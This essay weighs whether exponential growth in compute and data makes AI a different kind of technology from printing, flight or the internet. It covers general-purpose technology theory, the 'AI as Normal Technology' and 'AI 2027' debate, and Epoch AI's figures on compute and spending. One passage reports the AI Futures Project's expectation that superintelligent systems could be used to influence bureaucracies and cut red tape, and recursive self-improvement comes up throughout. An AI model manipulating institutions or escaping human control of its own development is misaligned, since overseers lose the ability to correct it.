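# Whether exponential scaling makes AI a different class of technology from flight, the printing press or the internet

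## What is in dispute, and the terms needed

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that would otherwise take human thought, such as translating, programming or proving theorems. Most progress since about 2010 has come from neural networks, programs that learn from examples. Developers have improved them largely by making them bigger and training them on more data, using computing power that has grown exponentially, meaning by a roughly constant factor each year. Some writers hold the different-class view, that this growth is carrying AI towards general intelligence, the ability to do, or learn to do, nearly all the mental work that people do, and that the histories of flight, printing and the internet are therefore poor guides to what AI will bring. On the same-class view, AI may matter a great deal, but it will affect society slowly, as earlier widely used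 technologies did, while people find applications for it and rearrange their work around them.

Both views had public advocates in late 2026. Brianna Rosen, who directs a programme on cyber technology policy at Oxford, told journalists before an AI summit in Dublin that past revolutions are poor guides to AI's speed and scale, according to Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*. The reporter called the danger "a false sense of security", because people who know that society absorbed the printing press and the internet may feel they already know how to absorb AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a November commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, Schlott (2026) called history "a helpful guide" and concluded from it that technology makes lives better.

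These two statements conflict less than they seem to. Rosen worries mostly about control. Experts disagree on whether anyone can make AI systems reliably follow human intent, and governments see little of the models that companies have not released. Schlott's claim is about how people's lives turn out. A technology could do serious damage in its early years, before anyone knows how to manage it, and still leave people richer in the end.

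Other statements of the two positions mix them. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) grants that AI will widen gaps in wealth and opportunity, but argues that progress has always done so. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, predicts that AI will split world history into a before and an after, yet he cites the first factories of northern England to show that some upheavals show early signs. Makrehchi (2025), an engineer, compares AI to nuclear technology in its risks, to the Industrial Revolution in its effect on work, and to the personal computer, internet and mobile phone in its place in the history of computing. He adds that every past upheaval eventually became governable. That is true, but the different-class view holds that AI may not follow the pattern of past upheavals, so the observation alone cannot settle the dispute.

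### How a model learns, and where the compute goes

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network that works on text. It is a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

At the start of training, the parameters are random and so is the output. Training then repeats one step an enormous number of times. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be a word or a piece of one). The training program computes a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the word that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The program then works out which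 small change to each parameter would lower the penalty, and makes those changes. The average penalty is the model's loss, or error. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this error to the model's size, its data or its compute.

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3 by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, suggests how a network can learn grammar and arithmetic that nobody programmed into it. The network can at first lower its loss by memorising sums that occur in the text. But text from the internet contains far too many sums to memorise, so at some point the most compact way to predict the digits after an equals sign is to do the addition. It is still an open question how far this account holds for abilities less clearly defined than addition.

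Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Gwern gives 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3's training, or 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine doing a million billion operations a second would have needed 3,640 days, about ten years, to do that many. Compute rises with the size of the network, because a bigger one needs more operations for each word, and with the amount of text.

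Developers can use compute at different points in a model's life. The first is pretraining, a long run over text that produces a system good at continuing documents but not necessarily useful. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer may be a person, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate a model's outputs so that it learns which responses are helpful and safe, according to the economics website Econlib. The scorer may also be a program that checks whether code runs or a mathematical answer is correct. AlphaZero, a system for playing chess and Go, needed only the results of games against itself, with no human openings or strategy.

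Developers can also spend compute after training, when the model answers questions. They may let it write out thousands of words of intermediate reasoning, or let it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt; neither changes the model's parameters. A developer pays for pretraining once per model, but someone pays for the compute used to answer each question, so an ability that depends on long, costly answers will reach fewer users until the price falls. "Scaling" here means improving models mainly by increasing the compute and data that go into them, and it can refer to any of these kinds of spending.

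### From a lesson about methods to a forecast with a date

The scaling idea entered the public debate in stages, and the claim became stronger at each. In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, compared ways of doing research. He argued that researchers keep trying to build human expertise into their programs, and that general methods which can use more computation keep overtaking such programs. In computer chess, brute-force search on special hardware beat programs that relied on expert knowledge. Econlib adds the example of computer vision, where programmers hand-designed procedures for detecting edges and shapes until networks trained on large collections of images did better.

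A year later, Gwern drew the scaling hypothesis from GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than its predecessor and could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word. The hypothesis is that simple units and simple learning rules are sufficient for intelligence when applied to varied enough experience at large enough scale. Gwern left open whether the 2020s would bring a "sigmoid or singularity", a curve that flattens out or one that keeps accelerating. In "Situational Awareness" (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, counted the tenfold increases in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) between GPT-2 and GPT-4, projected a similar number over the following years, and judged artificial general intelligence plausible by 2027.

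Econlib roughly accepts Sutton's lesson and rejects the rest. It grants that scaling works but doubts that scaling alone leads to superintelligence, because energy and data are finite and models still need human feedback and cleverer design. Part of this objection does not apply to Sutton, who favoured general learning methods and did not oppose inventing better ones. The limits on energy and data do matter for Aschenbrenner's date, which depends on the increases continuing. Econlib also reports a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which greater scale raises average quality but leaves errors that users cannot easily foresee. Such errors affect how far a business can rely on AI more than what AI can do at its best, and the two sides often talk past each other on this difference.

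### What counts as a general-purpose technology

When same-class writers say that AI resembles electricity or the internet, they usually mean that it is what economists call a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out this category in a 1995 paper, and later economists commonly take three criteria from it. A general-purpose technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), a summary by the US government's National Science Board, uses nearly the same test and includes steam engines, electricity and the internet among its examples.

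In a 2005 book, Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 general-purpose technologies, including printing, the airplane and the internet. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a later review by the same three, gives two definitions of the term. The narrower one requires a technology to have "many uses across most of the economy". The wider one, which they prefer, requires only that it be "widely used" there. Printing and the airplane meet only the wider definition. A press prints and an airplane carries things, so each has a single use, though a great many industries want it.

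The economic historian Joel Mokyr had already objected to this in *Economic Transformations* (2006), a review of the book, where he writes that ships and printing presses produce only one final output. He distinguishes an input used to make many other goods, such as electrical power, from a single product with many uses, such as print. Language models belong with electricity under this distinction, because firms build them into other products and use them for many different tasks.

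The boundary is hard to draw in other places too. Mokyr asks why the ball-bearing, the pulley and the lever shouldn't count if the engine and the wheel do. Bekar and colleagues require that a general-purpose technology have no close substitutes. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reply that even electricity had a close substitute in gas, and that gas companies competed hard with it for the household market in the 1930s. Bekar and colleagues concede that membership is a matter of degree. The electronic computer clearly became a general-purpose technology between 1950 and 1990, but nobody can name the year.

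Alexander Field, another economic historian, doubts that the category explains much. In passages that Bekar and colleagues quote, he points out that the single-purpose cotton gin arguably had large effects on productivity, while the general-purpose felt-tipped pen changed very little. He also asks whether steam, electricity and computing have enough shared history to justify a common label. Bekar and colleagues answer that the pen fails their test because it has many close substitutes. They add that all theories group unlike things together, as when economists speak of monopolies although no two are the same. They think the category is justified because it is useful in models of growth.

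This defence is fair for a theorist, but it gives a forecaster little to work with. The same economists deliberately leave economic effects out of their definition. They say lasers meet all their criteria, yet lasers fitted into the existing economy without much disruption. Only the early models of general-purpose technologies predicted that each new one must bring a slump or a surge in productivity, and their designers built them to give that result. The evidence is mixed even for electricity. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe a marked acceleration in American manufacturing after the First World War, as factories reorganised around electric power. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and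 found no general productivity boost from the spread of electricity.

Calling AI a "general-purpose technology" does not settle the dispute. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb observe in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* that each such technology brings its own benefit: steam supplied a new source of power, and the internet made communication easier. Someone who thinks AI belongs to a different class can accept the label and add that AI's benefit is mental work itself, including the work of inventing things.

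### From invention to diffusion

Much of the argument about speed depends on which stage of a technology's life you measure. Invention produces the first working version. Innovation turns it into a product or service in practical use. Adoption is an individual user's decision to start using it. Diffusion is its spread among the people and organisations that could use it, including the changes they make to use it well.

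Even the invention of electric power has no single date. Bekar and colleagues count the dynamo, which took practical form in 1867, along with the alternator, the transformer and transmission lines, while Field gives the decisive role to the steam turbine. Innovation came when companies began to sell current, as Thomas Edison's did from a power station in lower Manhattan in 1882. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor was an adopter, but at first the gain was often small. Steam-powered factories ran their machines from a central drive shaft and placed those that used the most power close to it. One large electric motor could turn the same shaft in the same building. The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, which let managers arrange machines in the order of the work and helped prepare the way for Ford's assembly line. The acceleration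 that David and Wright describe came half a century after the practical dynamo.

In AI, a model with a new ability is an invention, and a chatbot that anyone can open is an innovation. A law firm that buys access for its staff has adopted it. Diffusion would include the firm's decisions about who drafts documents, who checks them and what to charge. More compute and data directly affect invention. People who put AI in the same class as earlier technologies expect the later stages to move at the pace of human institutions, however fast the models improve. Their opponents reply that a sufficiently capable AI system could do part of the reorganising itself, which a dynamo could not.

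### What depends on the answer

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson thinks that the most urgent disputes over AI policy stem from this question. To represent the view that AI belongs in the same class as earlier technologies, he uses "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. On their account, bubbles, monopolies, displaced workers and an early period of poor safety are all normal for a major technology, and societies have dealt with them before. American meatpacking and coal mining, for example, went through years of disorder before regulation caught up. A government that accepts this view can learn from accidents as they happen and put its effort into competition law and help for displaced workers.

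The opposing camp expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. The first country to achieve this might gain a lasting advantage, and rules written after the first disasters could come too late. These risks are a reason for oversight in advance, and they make Rosen's complaint, as reported by Cybernews, more serious: governments lack the technical staff and the information about unreleased models that oversight would need.

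Forecasters face a similar choice. It is sensible to start from the record of how long earlier technologies took to spread if AI belongs in the same class, and from the trend in compute and capability if it doesn't, in which case the old adoption curves may mislead. Broad economic figures do little to show which view is right. Thompson noted in May 2026 that, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average, unemployment was under 5 percent, and employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable. The same-class view predicts this, but the different-class view is also consistent with it, as long as AI has not yet crossed the threshold at which it can do most mental work or improve itself. A government that waits for employment figures to settle the question may therefore lose the time it needs to prepare.

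## The two arguments and what each must assume

Someone who calls AI a different class of technology may mean that it is made differently, because developers multiply the compute and data year after year. They may mean that it does something different, which is general mental work. Or they may mean that its effects will be larger, or arrive sooner, than those of earlier technologies. A technology can be new in one of these respects and ordinary in the others. AlphaZero's training was a new way to make a chess program, but the program still only played board games and changed little outside the chess world. The atomic bomb did no mental work and didn't require doubling the inputs every year, yet it changed military strategy within a few years of 1945.

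Writers on AI combine these meanings in different ways. *The Economics of Technological Change* (Krugman, 2026) calls AI unprecedented but still looks to history and economic models for guidance. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) disputes the claim about mental work, arguing that it is a mistake to see large models mainly as intelligent agents. It describes them as combining features of earlier technologies, such as pictures and writing, and letting people use information that others have accumulated. That would make print a close relative of AI. Someone who puts AI in a different class could accept this account of today's models and still expect later ones to act much more on their own.

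### The different-class argument

Stated in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Compute and data will keep growing exponentially.
2. Models become more capable as these inputs grow.
3. The gains are general, so they reach most kinds of mental work and not only the tasks that developers trained for.
4. A general enough system can replace human thought, including the thought that goes into research.
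5. Earlier technologies followed the familiar slow pattern only because none of them could do that.

If all five are true, the histories of printing, flight and the internet are poor guides to AI, because in each case people still had to do the thinking.

Growing inputs and improving models are grounds only for expecting better AI. If the gains were not general, the result would be a collection of systems like AlphaZero, each superb at one thing. A system could also be useful across most mental work and still need people to choose the problems and check the answers, so the claim that AI can replace human thought needs separate support.

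In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a chart of how far AI had automated its research. Narayanan responded by warning against conflating several developments. Delegating a task to AI falls short of automating it, and automating individual tasks falls short of automating a whole process. Even an automated process may not speed up progress, and faster progress may not amount to recursive self-improvement or an "intelligence explosion", a runaway rise in capability. These distinctions help in interpreting an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores recently rose as much in one year as they would earlier have risen in two, and that AI help with code accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration, though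 it attached "substantial uncertainty" to the figure. If the estimate is right, it is evidence of faster progress, but it does not show whether AI could do the research alone.

The two camps also disagree about what AI would have to surpass to replace human thought. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with trained people who have good tools, including AI tools, so an advance in AI can also improve the human performance it is measured against. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform such people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They reasoned that much of the error in these tasks comes from chance, and that skilled people are already near the limit. The AI Futures Project, a research group in California, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), accepting that such limits exist but finding no reason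 to put them at the human level. Forecasters, for example, have improved a good deal since the 1980s, first because researchers identified unusually accurate individuals and later because they found better ways to combine many people's judgements.

The historical premise requires either that a shortage of thought caused most past delays, or that AI will be good enough at politics to remove the rest. The search for new factory layouts helped to delay electrification, and a machine that could think might have shortened it. Other delays have little to do with a shortage of thought. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the enormous costs of not modernising it have become apparent. A lack of agreement and reform is holding it back. The AI Futures Project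 expects AI companies with superintelligent systems to use them to overcome such obstacles too, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

### The same-class argument

Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" through the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, and wrote the guide that September to clear up misreadings. Their argument needs fewer premises:

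1. AI affects society when people build it into applications and adopt them. A better model in a laboratory changes little by itself.
2. People and institutions set the pace of both steps.
3. More capable AI does not remove those limits.

They conclude that AI will transform the economy and society, and that this will take decades. The word "normal" has misled many readers about the first point. Electricity and the internet are normal technologies in their sense, and the guide says that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They think AI could eventually automate most mental tasks, just as machines now do far more physical work than people do. They also warn that "normal" does not mean predictable, since cars and social media changed societies in ways that nobody could have predicted from the technology.

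The speed limits work differently at each stage. When developers build an application, AI often has to learn from real situations where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero could play against itself and improve within hours. Self-driving cars also improved through a feedback loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but this took over two decades because developers could not safely expand each round very far beyond the last. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra questioned Narayanan about this and distinguished the time developers spend waiting for data from the reluctance people may feel about being test subjects while a system still has bugs. The same problem is harder for scientific and social knowledge, because new drugs and economic policies require experiments on people.

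Once a product exists, users have to learn what it is good for, and no single user can change the laws or professional rules that may restrict its use. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the economy AI is entering is already full of technology and regulation. Earlier software has often sped up the parts of a job that AI can do, and the parts that still slow the job down frequently exist for legal or other outside reasons.

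Narayanan and Kapoor intend "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe present-day AI as a tool that people control, and predict that it will stay one for the foreseeable future. They offer this prediction as the median outcome and attach no probabilities. They say governments and companies should treat AI as a tool, keep control of it, and prepare to recover from surprises instead of trying to prevent them all. The prediction depends partly on this advice, because the guide says that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to AI systems. If governments or companies handed important decisions to AI against this advice, they would remove some of those limits, and the prediction could fail even if Narayanan and Kapoor were right about how technologies usually spread.

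The AI Futures Project complains that it could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to commit to a date for transformative AI. It infers that they have a gap of 50 to 100 years in mind from their remark that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have predicted electricity, but it calls this a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 make sense only within the other worldview, because so much depends on what people decide. The record of Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, offers some support for this. According to the guide, his 2021 essay about the years to 2026 was strikingly accurate on the technology and mostly wrong about its social effects, as he later conceded. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor's view is harder to prove wrong because it gives no dates.

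### Why growing inputs do not settle the matter

Interest in "AI as Normal Technology" surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many people were disappointed by it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the paper, did not welcome this reason for agreeing with them. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a weak model doesn't support their view and a breakthrough wouldn't count against it.

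Exponential growth in inputs is therefore not enough to show that AI is a different class of technology. The growth might also improve ability less than it seems to, if each further gain takes several times as much compute as the last.

They are not necessary either. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and suggests that self-driving cars have taken so much longer because AI learns less from each example. A research group might one day find a method as efficient as the teenager's. If that method led to a general system that could do research, the rest of the different-class argument would still follow, even with no further growth in compute and data. More efficient learning would also weaken the case for speed limits, but it would address only half of Cotra's description. It would shorten the wait for data, but people might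 be just as reluctant to let the system practise on them.

The growth in inputs gives us a reason to expect general systems soon and a way to estimate when they will arrive. This evidence about timing matters a great deal to policymakers, but it cannot show what happens once such systems exist.

Members of the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI agents outdo people at virtually every task within two years. In their reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, they call the disagreement "paradigmatic" and trace it to their expectation that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement and come out of it able to do things that make objections based on today's models irrelevant. They treat compute as one contributor to that loop, along with better algorithms and AI's own help with research.

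The group answers the objection about slow diffusion in the same way. It thinks the most important adopters will be AI companies, the government and the military. Slow uptake by hospitals would matter little if the companies, which face light regulation and know their own products, could use AI to build better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that automation in AI research would probably increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there need be no jump, but answers that smooth growth can still be very fast.

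In its reply, the AI Futures Project also makes an argument about adoption that does not depend on self-improvement. It argues that because AI is general and somewhat like a human assistant, people can use it at work without waiting for an institution to approve it, as many doctors already do with ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that figures on this kind of use mix serious uses with trivial ones, such as transcribing dictated notes. Even if the AI Futures Project is right, easy adoption would only mean that AI follows the usual course of a new technology faster, so the claim that AI is "profoundly abnormal" still depends on the self-improvement loop.

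Narayanan and Kapoor give self-improvement little space because they draw a different conclusion from it. They argue that a system that redesigned itself would still face external obstacles, so better design alone would not lead to superintelligence. They also believe the field is nowhere near achieving such self-improvement, but this is a secondary point. Each camp has complained that the other's reply misses the central issue.

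### Positions between the two camps

In an interview with Narayanan published in the online magazine *Persuasion* in July 2026, Yascha Mounk agreed strongly that the change brought by AI would take decades, but was unsure whether they agreed about where it would end. Something as big as electricity seemed to him "pretty abnormal" however long it took. He suggested that companies today may want a human to blame when something fails, but that companies built around AI from the start might need far fewer people to exercise judgement. Narayanan recognised this as a key disagreement with critics who share his timescale. He expects people to keep deciding what is worth doing and taking responsibility for the result, even where AI does the work in between.

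If the change is slow, governments have time to retrain workers and amend laws. But whether there will be enough work to retrain people for depends on how large the change is. A country could use the time well and still end up with an economy in which human thought is worth much less.

Change might also be fast and large without runaway self-improvement. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), expects AI to advance incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, but sees no sign yet of a feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published the essay on his blog, is agnostic about the loop and doubts that the question matters much in practice, because he thinks the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" either way.

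Three people who wrote *AI 2027* and two of their opponents published a joint essay in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Some of them had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and had been surprised to find none. The essay defines "strong AGI" as systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. All five agree that AI is, broadly speaking, a normal technology until such systems exist, and that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not be normal at all.

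The second agreement is a small concession, because hardly anyone could call strong AGI normal when it is defined as better than people at moving to new tasks as old ones disappear. The two sides disagree about whether a laboratory could build it, for example by scaling up language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need a long feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* team sees current developments as early signs of strong AGI. When the essay appeared in November 2025, their median dates for it were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

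The two camps expect similar things in the next few years, so many events that make news, such as a record benchmark score or an embarrassing failure, will be weak evidence for either view. All five thought it possible that AI would beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. None would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

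### What each side cannot give up

Advocates of the different-class view must assume that AI will be able to do general mental work without people holding it back. They must also assume that such a system will overcome the remaining obstacles in the world, or that those obstacles will matter little. They don't need the public to adopt AI quickly or its abilities to jump suddenly, and they could accept a slowdown in compute if better algorithms made up for it. The AI Futures Project also needs AI to be able to do AI research without people holding it back, because it relies on self-improvement for both its dates and the size of the change it predicts. Someone who shares Smith's expectation for 2040 doesn't need self-improvement, but without it depends more heavily on compute, data and ordinary human research continuing to deliver large gains for another decade or more.

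Narayanan and Kapoor can accept rapid progress in capability, saturated benchmarks and a very large eventual transformation, but not that a laboratory could produce strong AGI within a decade and see it deployed. The joint essay says that if this happened, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. They must also assume that limits outside AI will continue to apply however capable AI becomes. The guide extends this claim to self-improving AI, although they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved. By July 2026 Narayanan had stated this condition more prominently. In his conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* he called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as self-improvement might bring, but he still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

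In his September note on Anthropic's chart, Narayanan welcomes the human bottleneck in AI research because people stay in control as long as they oversee the process at enough points. He thinks a fully closed loop could break that control, and he wants regulators to target such loops. The same-class view therefore also assumes that companies will keep people in the process, or that governments will make them do so, even where removing people would speed up the research.

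## How fast compute and data have grown, and how long they can

The first premise of the different-class argument is that compute and data will keep growing exponentially, as they have until now. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models (the most advanced of their time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown about 10,000-fold in total among the top five models.

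Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six times a year for the growth in training compute. The difference compounds, so over five years the lower rate multiplies compute by about 1,000 and the higher rate by nearly 8,000. The most recent part of the trend is the least certain. In July 2026 the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still the one for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 1,600 times GPT-3's. No public estimate of training compute seems to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, whose developers keep such details secret. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models are limited after early 2025.

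There is indirect evidence that the growth has continued. OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled each year from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is also growing fourfold a year, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But these totals include the compute used to answer customers' questions, so they are a poor measure of any single training run.

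Companies disclose even less about their training data, but for some models the amount can be roughly estimated from compute and parameter count. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Dividing GPT-3's compute by six times its 175 billion parameters gives about 300 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing that by six times the model's 405 billion parameters gives about 16 trillion tokens. Judging by these two models alone, the amount of training text grew by around 2.6 times a year between 2020 and 2024.

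AI data centres have grown as well. In September 2024 the largest known one was xAI's Colossus 1, with the computing capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit. By November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI estimated in June that the record capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, with a range of 2.3 to 5.1 when it varied the data to allow for errors. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for electric power doubles every ten months.

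*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total was $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to be $755 billion in 2026. Some of this pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but most of the increase is for AI.

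Epoch AI's estimates of the various growth rates differ a good deal:

| What is growing | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 7 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Electric power of the largest data centre | 2.3× | 10 months |
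| Capital expenditure of the biggest cloud companies | 1.7× | 1.3 years |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years |

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown twice as fast as the supply of new chips. This was possible because those runs started as a small share of all AI computing, but they can keep growing faster than the total only until they make up most of it.

### Money, better chips and longer runs

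Epoch AI attributes the growth of training compute since 2018 to three factors. Each year, the number of chips in a training run grew by a factor of 1.69, the length of the run by 1.53, and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, where factors that multiply can be added, the extra chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, the longer runs for a third, and the faster chips for the rest.

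When the growth in training compute is broken down by cost, more than three-quarters of it comes from spending more, and less than a quarter from cheaper computation. Training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year. Together these give a factor of about 5.2, close to the observed fivefold growth, though the periods do not match exactly. The spending share includes the cost of longer training runs, which occupy the chips for more days.

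Longer training runs will probably be the first source of growth in training compute to run out. Developers don't want to spend much more than nine months on a run, because better methods appear in the meantime and would leave the finished model out of date. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. It estimates that runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Without that increase, fivefold annual growth in compute would slow to about 3.6-fold, unless companies bought chips faster to make up the difference.

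### How unusual such growth is

In its 2024 report, Epoch AI compared training compute, which it then thought was growing fourfold a year, with some of the fastest technological expansions on record. Mobile phone adoption doubled each year from 1980 to 1987, solar capacity grew by a factor of 1.5 a year from 2001 to 2010, and the sequencing of human genomes grew by a factor of 3.3 a year from 2008 to 2015. Training compute grew faster than all three, but it is an input to a handful of very large projects, while phone adoption measures users and genome sequencing measures output. The computing power of all new AI chips would be a fairer match for solar capacity. It grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, which is faster than solar or phones grew but slower than genome sequencing. Seven years of sequencing at its peak rate amount to growth of more than 4,000-fold, so AI's 10,000-fold growth since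 2020 is remarkable but not unique.

These rates also don't measure how much better the models have become. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has lately risen by a steady 14 points a year, while the compute used for the models has multiplied.

The obvious comparison within computing is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. According to DataHub's *The Trillion-Fold Rise*, the compute used to train AI grew at roughly that pace until about 2010 and has grown faster since. Doubling every two years means growing 1.41 times a year, which is also Epoch AI's figure for the speed of AI chips. The faster growth has therefore come from developers buying many more chips and running them for longer. This affects how long the growth can last. Moore's law gave customers more calculation for the same money, so it could run for decades without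 taking a larger share of anyone's income, whereas AI's growth since 2012 has needed a larger share nearly every year.

Wachter and Wachter put the five firms' capital expenditure at 2.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 2026, up from 0.6 percent in 2022. This overstates investment in the United States, since the firms also build abroad. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, counted only investment inside the country and estimated AI's share at about 0.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

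Historical estimates vary even more. Paul Kedrosky, a technology analyst whose estimates Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported, puts American railroad investment at 6 percent of GDP. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, gives 2 to 3 percent for the boom of the 1870s. The two estimates may cover different years, and nineteenth-century GDP figures were reconstructed later. In Britain, railway investment peaked in the 1840s at 7 percent of GDP, half of all the country's investment, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*. So AI spending has reached the scale of the American railroads if the low estimate is right, but it is well below the British peak on any estimate.

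The British boom also ended quickly. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* describes total investment in Britain rising from 5 to 13 percent of GDP between 1844 and 1847, then falling by half while unemployment doubled. A few years of very fast growth in spending are common in the history of technology and don't show that the growth will continue.

### Why the growth in spending has to slow

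A simple sum shows how soon AI spending would run out of room. After first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported. Wachter and Wachter project US GDP of about $31.5 trillion in 2026, growing by 3 percent a year. If both rates continued, spending would pass GDP after *n* years, where

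725 × 1.77ⁿ = 31,500 × 1.03ⁿ, so *n* = ln(31,500/725) ÷ ln(1.77/1.03) ≈ 7.0.

If the current trend continued, the four firms would spend $1.3 trillion in 2027, $4 trillion in 2029 and $12.6 trillion in 2031. In 2033 they would spend $39 trillion, slightly more than the entire output of the United States. The firms do business worldwide, but using world output as the ceiling would add only about two years. The early part of this path is not absurd. Wachter and Wachter quote Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as expecting "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029", which is in line with the trend. The later part is impossible unless the economy starts growing far faster.

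The leading developers can increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole for a while, because they started with a small share of the total. Epoch AI estimated in a May 2026 analysis that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they began with 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI begins to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

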